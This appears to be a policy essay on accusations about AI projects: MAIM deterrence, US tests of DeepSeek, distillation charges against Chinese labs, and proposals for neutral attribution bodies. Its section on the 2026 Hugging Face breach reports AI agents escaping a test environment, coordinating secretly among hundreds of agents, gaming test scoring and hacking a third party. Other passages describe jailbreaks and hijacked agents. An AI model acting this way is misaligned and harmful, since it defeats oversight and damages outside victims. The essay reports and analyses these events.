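Accusations about AI would matter more if states were prepared to act on them by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states already are, or soon will be. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. A state that controlled such a system might dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody, so rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

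They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data or computations used to train a model, which they compare to Stuxnet;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
- missile strikes on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

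For the threat of sabotage to work, states have to detect dangerous projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy. They claim that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most companies. States also have to judge what they find, and a data centre that serves a chatbot to consumers may look much like one that is training a destabilising model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets, but admit that this is speculative. They describe defining thresholds for action as an open-ended problem that will need constant adjustment.

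Each side's readiness to sabotage also has to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war. Both sides have to stay vulnerable too, so Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

These requirements conflict. Covert sabotage appeals to Hendrycks and colleagues because training results are hard to predict, so a failed run need not look suspicious. But in the model by Vićić and colleagues, such sabotage loses its advantage once the target expects it, and deterrence depends on the target expecting it. Governments might try to do both by sabotaging quietly and warning the target privately. That would fit Carson's argument about limiting escalation, but other states tempted to race would not receive the warning.

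### What critics of MAIM doubt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take deterrence seriously as an alternative to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field, but they doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the need for large, visible data centres, so threats against them would slow progress only for a while. Well-protected projects might also become resistant to cyberattacks. The threat would then depend on missiles, and one mistake could be disastrous. They imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state fires on the building and risks a nuclear war.

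They also point out that MAIM works only if the main states already believe in it. Each must think its rivals consider advanced AI dangerous or valuable enough to attack over. Still, they do not reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot determine which risk is greater.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a similar conclusion about what they call the Threat of Sabotage. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with a high risk of losing control under an American national project or light regulation. They prefer an internationally agreed ability to halt AI development. They think the sabotage scenario stays stable only if states can see one another's projects clearly and can disrupt them.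 Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to observe and sabotage it, a narrow range to maintain as the technology changes.

Governments may not want to stay in that range. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields identified and ranked the most important steps in AI security. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security and disclose that they could profit from its recommendations. But the ranking is unsurprising. MAIM requires governments to accept that other states can wreck their most valuable projects, which security experts advise them to prevent.

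### A skewed accuser with the power to sabotage

The same calculation about restraint applies when the penalty is a sabotaged project instead of a public accusation. Accusing too readily is more dangerous under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because one state can act alone. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the least careful rival has a large influence on every state's incentives.

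Suppose a careful rival would sabotage a racing project 60 percent of the time and a compliant one 10 percent of the time. Compliance then reduces the risk by 50 percentage points. If there is also a careless rival, which acts independently and would sabotage a racing project 70 percent of the time and a compliant one 50 percent of the time, a racing project faces an 88 percent chance of sabotage and a compliant one 55 percent. Compliance now reduces the risk by only 33 points, even though the project has more rivals. With two careless rivals instead, the chances are 91 and 75 percent, and compliance reduces the risk by only 16 points.

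A developer in that position has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors. It may do better to hide its work or finish before anyone can stop it. The accuser could then cite the hiding as evidence of guilt in its next accusation. A government that exaggerates what it knows about a rival's AI project could thus create the secret project it feared, and bring about the mistaken strike that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

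Staying silent about an ally's project has a different effect under MAIM than in ordinary diplomacy. If the United States says nothing about a reckless project in an allied country, China can still sabotage it. One-sided accusations therefore need not produce one-sided restraint, as long as both blocs are about equally able to see and disrupt each other's work. If one side becomes much better protected, its developers have little to fear from sabotage, and its public silence about them removes another check. Its rival then faces a competitor that races unchecked, as in the last row of the table on restraint.

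Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same effect with a payoff table that represents the case for racing. If the other side holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other side races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The gain from racing is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, but they caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the table does not establish that the gain doubles. In their revised table, which is more sceptical about what the winner of a race would get, racing brings no advantage unless the other side also races. A state's restraint then depends entirely on what it thinks its competitor is doing.

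An unfounded claim that a rival is racing can be as harmful as an unfounded claim that it has hacked someone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that the major powers were not yet in a race to AGI, and cited research that found no good evidence of China pursuing one. They warned that states that race because they assume their opponents will do so may cause the race themselves. Under Carnegie and Carson's threat mechanism, even a true claim could have this effect if the accuser cannot stop the project and third countries respond by building their own.

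The nuclear comparison is incomplete, however, because a country's own bomb offers some protection against a neighbour's, while its own superintelligence project offers little protection if a neighbour loses control of one. When a developer is accused of carelessness, other states have more reason to demand safeguards than to copy its project, so publicity is less likely to backfire. An ally's carelessness is also as dangerous as a rival's. Intelligence partners and regulators in friendly countries are often better placed than a hostile spy agency to notice it, so if they stayed silent, the warning most likely to come in time would be lost.

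False accusations can also arise because sabotage can look like ordinary failure. Large training runs sometimes go wrong for technical reasons, and under MAIM every failure could also be an attack. A government that already expects the worst of a rival would be inclined to blame it. If the rival had done nothing, it would face an unprovoked accusation, perhaps followed by real sabotage of its own projects. Edwards and colleagues' warning about accidents would then apply, and each government would believe the other had attacked first.

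## What accusations about AI projects have looked like so far

American companies and officials made a series of accusations against Chinese AI developers in 2026, in a pattern that resembled past accusations about hacking. Companies usually spoke first, the government repeated and widened the charges, and Beijing accused Washington of double standards. But that same year, OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and outside investigators published a detailed account of how it happened. No Western government has done the equivalent for Stuxnet, so accusations about AI may not be as one-sided as accusations about hacking.

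### Tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published results for three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and four American ones. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its own rules), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model (programs that act on their own) were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

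This was an accusation of unsafe release, and the center supported it better than most governments support their cyber accusations. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, claimed more than the results supported. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous, but the center had tested only one foreign developer, DeepSeek.

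The center is also set up to scrutinize Chinese developers more than American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Its tasks include assessing American systems too, but it mainly serves American developers as a point of contact for testing and joint research.

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The center scored models the way some school exams score students, with tasks as the questions. A model's chance of solving a task rises with its ability relative to the task's difficulty, and a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving the same task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4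 had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of only about two months. The center reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, and the disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, which the center built itself and keeps private, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Keeping a test private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking the center's work. The center did fix its list of tests before it saw any results. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to publish.

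Both reports include American models for comparison. The September 2025 summary pools them into a single figure of 8 percent, so readers can't tell which American model did worst. The center has also published unflattering results about an American model. NIST lists among the center's work a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The results came out in late 2024, when both bodies had other names. The American testers reported that they got past the built-in safeguards they tried on Claude in most cases. They added that this was in line with earlier research on other systems, and nobody in the government presented it as a reason to avoid American AI.

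The difference in tone is partly justified, because a model that complies with 94 percent of malicious requests deserves a harsher report than one that complies with 8 percent. If an American model did as badly as DeepSeek's, the center's treatment of it would show whether the center was being selective. But the Action Plan's order to publish covers only evaluations of Chinese models.

### Copying by distillation

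American accusers complained much more often about copying than about safety. Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without having its weights. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The most valuable answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because they show the student how to work through a problem as well as the solution.

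Nearly every large developer distils its own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic called this legitimate and objected only to competitors who did it covertly. It said that three Chinese developers had sent its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its ban on use from China. That averages fewer than 700 requests per account, which helps to explain why no single account needed to look suspicious.

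Anthropic traced the accounts much as a threat-intelligence firm traces hackers, by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the data attached to each request. It linked some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. For MiniMax, it compared the traffic with the company's published product plans. It also said other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions but did not publish the addresses, account names or logs.

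DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for the least traffic, about 150,000 of more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million. A small set of well-chosen answers can be worth more than a large one, so volume is a poor measure of value. Still, anyone who heard only that DeepSeek had copied Claude on an industrial scale would overestimate its share of the traffic.

Fortune (2026) treated the affair as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic had an interest in the answer, since it competes with the companies it named and used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It claimed that much of the Chinese developers' rapid progress came from American models, and warned that illicitly copied models were unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. The center's results for DeepSeek are consistent with that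 warning, but they do not show that copying was the cause, because a developer can neglect safeguards without copying anything.

Officials took up the charge within two months:

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | What the accuser made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Number of exchanges for each, and a description of how it traced them |
| 23 April | White House science office | Unnamed entities, mostly based in China | A memo describing proxy accounts and jailbreaks |
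| 24 April | State Department | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Nothing officially; the press reported a cable to US diplomats |
| July | Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office | Moonshot | A claim that it had tried to copy Anthropic's Fable model |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | The models each company had targeted, and its methods |
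| September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese laboratories | An account of further campaigns against Claude |

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the April memo could complicate a planned visit by President Trump to Beijing. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* pointed out that the debate had until then relied on disclosures by the complaining companies. Its author favoured sanctions on the Chinese developers but conceded that the public record did not show how much distillation had contributed to any particular model.

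### How much the September advisory added

The advisory of 8 September is the most detailed accusation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said, for example, that Moonshot had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also said the companies had spread their requests across several cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection.

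An accusation from three intelligence and security agencies carries more weight than one from a single company with a grievance, but part of the advisory seems to come from that company. In February, Anthropic described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and a network that ran more than 20,000 fake accounts. Each point also appears in SecureWorld's account of the advisory or in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The joint accusations over WannaCry also relied partly on a shared analysis. The advisory adds three companies that Anthropic did not name in February, and it covers campaigns against OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

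The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld observed that the agencies offered no direct evidence that Beijing had directed or coordinated anything. Awareness is a much weaker charge than the one the United States made against North Korea in 2017, and it would not by itself make China legally responsible for what the companies did. The agencies may have chosen the wording because it was what they could support. It still links the Chinese government to the offence, and few readers will draw the distinctions a lawyer would.

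Some of the best independent evidence that Chinese developers trained models on American models' answers came in November from Reuters journalists, who reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and official documents. The Straits Times carried their report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having another OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in other languages. These projects are small compared with the millions of exchanges alleged in the American accusations, and Reuters described no paper in which researchers admitted to using fake accounts.

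Reuters also found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, though they contain no instruction to copy American models. The public record therefore shows that Beijing knew about distillation in general, but the documents do not show whether officials knew that companies were using fraudulent accounts.

### China's replies

Beijing denied the charges each time. After the April cable, TechRadar cited an earlier Chinese embassy statement that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. On 9 September Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies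 also use, accused Washington of double standards, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The state-run Global Times claimed that the advisory provided no evidence. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, also repeated the Commerce Ministry's July claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Both points are overstated. The agencies listed methods and targets in detail, but they did not release the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust the agencies' reading of them. The comparison with American companies leaves out a difference in licensing. Many Chinese developers release their models under permissive licences, as Just Security mentions,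 whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. An American startup that trains on a freely licensed Chinese model has probably broken no agreement, and Chen and Li named no American company that had broken one.

The charge of double standards is stronger against the language of the accusations than against their substance. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a civil matter, but when Chinese companies do it, American officials call it "malicious" and a threat to national security. Scholars at Fudan University made this complaint about the April memo, arguing that Washington had turned a technical dispute into a policy campaign because it was worried about China's open models.

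Officials could reasonably answer that the scale, the fake identities and the possible military use set the Chinese campaigns apart, much as the United States distinguished in 2014 between stealing for commercial advantage and ordinary spying. That position would be stronger if the FBI had issued a similar advisory about an American company that had opened thousands of fake accounts to copy a competitor. It is not known whether any American company has done so, so the evidence is too weak to call this over-accusation. The core claim, that Chinese developers trained on answers from American models without permission, is well supported, but there is much less support for the claims that this is the main reason for their progress and that Beijing knew about it.

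Moonshot rejected the accusation outright. It had told Chinese media that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both explanations could be partly true, because a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on answers from someone else's model. VOA also reports that OpenAI has separately linked part of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot, which is a weaker claim than accusing the company itself.

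### What happened to the accused

The accusations quickly led to threats of penalties, but the penalties were slow to follow. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, which the United States had already used against NSO Group, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration had already considered listing Chinese AI developers. In April a House committee had passed a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions. The cybersecurity newsletter *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) doubted that any of this would frighten the Chinese laboratories. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the United States had put no company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

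Two other measures seem to have done more. First, American developers made their models harder to copy. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to collect the model's reasoning. Second, on 19 November a Commerce Department rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. Z.AI missed its planned release of its next flagship model that month. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

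If that source is right, Z.AI had depended on answers from American models, and the safeguards achieved what public naming had not. The blame game predicts this for an attacker that blame cannot hurt. But one anonymous source is weak evidence, and the same week Z.AI released a smaller model that it said could match much larger ones. It is also hard to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the new chip rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects anti-distillation efforts to slow updates to existing models in the near term, and limits on computing power to affect the large training runs behind new ones.

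Public accusations may have led Chinese developers to seek clearer rules. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Since then, according to one person who spoke to Reuters, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argued that accusations can help to define a rule even when the accused feels no shame, and this looks like a small example. The accusations would probably be more useful if accusers specified exactly where that line was, since the companies do not seem to know.

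### Accusing users of an American model

Anthropic had made a different kind of accusation in November 2025, about harmful use. It announced that hackers it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

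Security researchers complained that the company had released almost nothing they could check. Reports on hacking campaigns normally include indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and samples of malicious files, so that other organisations can look for the same intruders, but Anthropic published none. It also didn't explain how it had connected the hackers to the Chinese government. Some critics doubted the 80 to 90 percent figure as well, partly because Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or invented login details that did not work.

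The criticism resembles SentinelOne's criticism of Chinese accusations, which also withheld the technical proof. Anthropic did have evidence that no outside investigator could match, because the hackers had typed their instructions into its own system. That makes its account of what they did with Claude fairly credible, but it has no comparable advantage in identifying who employed them. Anthropic was also admitting that its product had helped to attack other people, which a company can do more comfortably when the attacker is a foreign government.

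### When the agents belonged to OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents, rather than a foreign attacker, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories (dates from Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

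On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its own findings. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

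The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents had originally been trying to cheat the test's automatic scoring, because many of them believed their tasks were impossible. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Investigators examined the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator.

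This is far more than anyone has published about a Chinese developer, and more than governments usually publish about a hacking group. The investigators could produce it because OpenAI let them in, so the best-documented case of dangerous development in 2026 is one in which the accused organisation cooperated. OpenAI could also shape the account, and it stressed that the test conditions did not reflect its normal products and that no customer data was affected. Six days is a short time to check a company's account, and METR called its own investigation brief.

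Outsiders then found activity that OpenAI had not fully described. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun sending unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, two months before the breach. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for weaknesses, though nothing showed that they had got in at that point. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in the Straits Times, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had disclosed the May event and had told Hugging Face privately about the new findings. The researchers said the activity went beyond what OpenAI's August report had described. Outsiders also traced other incidents to agents they linked to OpenAI, including one that affected RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged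 some of these only after the claims became public.

OpenAI's record is therefore mixed. It reported the main breach within two days of noticing it, but outsiders brought some of the rest to light. The first disclosure helped them do so. A researcher at the American firm SentinelOne said that the May activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", a comparison he could make because that behaviour was by then public.

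In July, OpenAI itself did not detect the agents for about six days after they had finished. Such a delay would matter more if states expected to sabotage one another's AI projects, as the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) foresee. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing would have seen a skilled intrusion from an American company's systems, and an honest American official would have denied it. No person had ordered the attack, so investigators, who usually look for whoever gave the order, would probably have settled on the wrong suspect.

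### How far the OpenAI case counts against omission

The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that a Western AI developer's misconduct can become public quickly, with the developer named. An American company admitted to the breach, American researchers investigated it, and a researcher at an American security firm publicly supported a further finding against the same company. Jason Healey and other critics of Stuxnet had nothing comparable to work with. The public would know much less about the breach if Western institutions protected AI developers as thoroughly as they have protected Western intelligence services.

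However, omitting names is something governments do, and most of the naming in the OpenAI case came from private parties, whose reasons differ from a government's. Hugging Face had been attacked and was entitled to an explanation. OpenAI would have risked a worse scandal by hiding a breach that Hugging Face could investigate on its own. The researchers gained recognition for their work, and they did not depend on OpenAI the way Belgium's prosecutors depended on the United States for intelligence about terrorism.

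It is possible to put rough numbers on how little one case transfers to the other. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Western governments would and would not expose a dangerous secret AI project run by an ally. The invented figures below show how far three events should change that view:

| Event | Chance if governments would expose an ally | Chance if they would not | Observer's new estimate that they would |
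|---|---|---|---|
| A developer admits its own incident | 80 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| A government criticises one of its own companies | 60 percent | 50 percent | 55 percent |
| A government names an ally's secret project | 20 percent | 1 percent | 95 percent |

A developer's admission doesn't change the estimate, because companies have their own reasons for admitting what they did. A government's criticism of a domestic company changes it only slightly, because governments routinely investigate, fine and criticize their own companies, and doing so risks neither an alliance nor a source of intelligence. Someone who thinks governments protect their leading technology companies almost as closely as their spies would choose a larger gap in the second row, and would learn more from such criticism. Only the case in the last row would test the prediction properly, and nothing like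 it is on the public record.

A classified project would lack most of what made the Hugging Face case visible. It would have no customers and perhaps no outside victim, its staff could face prosecution for talking, and nobody could invite METR in for six days. Even commercial developers decide how much outsiders can see. Chen and Li relay a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which led some in the British government to fear that American companies were following their own government's protectionism. If that is correct, even a close ally's official testers can be denied access to a model that the public can soon buy. They would be even less likely to get access to a model that an intelligence agency was training for its own use.

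The closest thing to an accusation about a Western state's conduct towards AI was China's complaint about the NightEagle hackers, whose connection to the US government is unproven.

Openness also distorts comparisons between countries. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about distillation, and no Chinese developer is known to have let foreign investigators examine a serious incident as OpenAI did. Judging safety by the number of admitted incidents would therefore make the silent developers look safest. The cyber record has the opposite bias, making the West's rivals look most active. Readers will tend to learn of American AI failures from American disclosures and of Chinese ones from American accusations, two kinds of evidence that are hard to compare.

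## Proposals for accusations that do not depend on alliance

Western governments had allies to protect when they declined to name the makers of Stuxnet. Several researchers and companies have proposed giving the job of attribution to a body that has no allies. Whether such a body would have named Stuxnet's makers depends on who could bring a case, what evidence the body would see and who could block its finding.

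### Bodies that include governments

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published the earliest of the main proposals in 2014. Jason Healey, the critic Lewis had answered over Stuxnet, and his co-authors wanted a council of states that would reach a consensus on who had carried out an illegal cyber campaign and then settle the dispute. The proposed council would consider only attacks serious enough to count as armed conflict, and its findings would lead to enforcement, according to *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, a survey of the proposals by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues at Georgia Tech.

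Stuxnet wrecked machinery in another country, so the case that it crossed that threshold is stronger than for almost any other operation of its time. But a council that works by consensus can't name a member that objects, and a council without the United States would have had little influence. The hack of Belgacom destroyed nothing, so it would have fallen outside the council's remit.

In 2016 Microsoft proposed a body in which technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would work together. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Grindal and colleagues found it unclear whether governments would control the body or share control with the other participants, and they expected problems if its decisions had to be unanimous.

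The IAEA is also an awkward model, because its inspectors measure uranium at sites that governments have declared under a treaty, and no government declares its hacking tools. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz while Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges there, but their job was to monitor Iran, not to identify its attacker.

Three Russian writers suggested an international court or arbitration panel for cyber conflicts between governments. Iran could have complained to it about Stuxnet. But such courts generally need both sides to accept their authority, and the United States had no reason to appear over an operation it would not admit to.

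### RAND's consortium without governments

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study sponsored by Microsoft, contains the most detailed design. It proposes a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes, and suggests firms from rival countries as possible members, among them Symantec, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Huawei. The study excludes states on the grounds that they rely on evidence they will not share and accuse for political purposes. It also excludes them to prevent omissions, since it argues they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations.

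A case would begin with a request from the victim, who would open its networks to a small team of investigators. Members would analyse the evidence separately, so that firms would not have to reveal their methods to competitors. They would then look for a common conclusion. If they disagreed, the consortium would publish majority and minority opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. It would state how confident it was, give the parties concerned time to respond before publication, and release its evidence, but it would not recommend any punishment.

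The consortium would choose its cases from those submitted. Davis and colleagues suggest that a minority of members should be able to put a case on the list, citing the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices are enough. In a consortium of 30, the same proportion would be 14 votes. If ten members came from outside the Western alliance and all wanted to examine a Western operation, they would need four Western votes, compared with six under majority rule. The rule would make it harder, though not impossible, to keep such cases off the list.

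The consortium would still have had difficulty attributing Stuxnet. Iran would have had to let outsiders, some of them employees of American firms, examine the computers that ran its enrichment plant. The consortium could decide who counted as a victim, so a Western company that had paid to remove the worm might have applied instead. But then the investigators would have had roughly the evidence that Symantec and others already had. That evidence was enough to explain what the worm did, but the best-known accusation against the United States and Israel came from David Sanger's reporting in the New York Times, which Davis and colleagues think may have drawn on leaks. The consortium would probably have named nobody before Sanger's account appeared in 2012, and published a cautious finding afterwards. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases need government intelligence, and propose that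 the consortium should say when it can't reach a conclusion.

They do not settle who would fund the organisation. Philanthropists might pay at first, or companies such as Verizon, Intel and Microsoft. If the companies paid, American firms would be funding investigations of the American government. Grindal and colleagues see the same problem with government funding, and ask whether a country would finance an organisation whose task was to root out its own spying. They also doubt that security firms with better forensic skills than most states would work for it without payment.

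### A network that would name nobody

Grindal, Kuerbis and the Georgia Tech professor Milton Mueller belonged to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that did more than most to turn these ideas into an organisation. *Cyber Attribution* (2019), the group's article in the Cyber Defense Review, argues that without institutions that have procedural checks, an accusation is just one country pointing at its adversary. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber-accountability*, Mueller thought a treaty was hardly feasible and preferred a body independent of states.

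Private parties were already making most public accusations about cyber operations. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 incidents that the Council on Foreign Relations listed for 2016 to early 2018. Someone had publicly named a culprit in 70 of them. Private parties, including news organisations, did so alone in 48 cases, governments alone in 15, and both in seven. The group wanted common standards and outside review for these accusations. However, Kuerbis, Badiei and colleagues acknowledge in *Understanding transnational attribution* that private investigators do not necessarily have an incentive to publish their findings.

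Baksh (2019), in *Scholars lead push on developing independent, transnational centers to 'vet' cyber-attack attributions*, quotes a warning that governments may have reason to blame the wrong party or to blame nobody. In August of that year about two dozen people, including one from China and one from Russia, met in Switzerland to discuss a remedy. Internet Governance Project's *Just the facts* (2019) describes the resulting plan, in which a network of universities and security firms would pick an incident, spend up to 12 months establishing the facts and have members review each other's work. The network would not name a culprit, partly to avoid making governments uncomfortable, but each member could decide for itself whether to name one.

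The Internet Governance Project called this restriction "too clever by half", because governments and companies could still quote only the facts that suited them. It wanted the network to issue joint statements. Under the original plan, the network would have produced a good technical history of Stuxnet but left the accusation to the same firms and governments that had avoided making it. Even this modest plan does not seem to have led to a working institution, and none of the larger proposed bodies exists.

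### What the UN talks did with the idea

UN member states discussed an impartial attribution body between 2021 and 2025, in a cyber security working group open to all of them. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, reports that Cuba, China and Pakistan suggested creating one. Viet Nam wanted agreed technical standards for attribution, and Iran wanted a dedicated body of law. The United States, Germany, France and Switzerland were among the states that described attribution as a national prerogative or explained how they did it on their own. Russia argued that accusations "must be proven and substantiated by undisputable technical facts", which would turn the voluntary expectation of 2015 into something closer to a duty.

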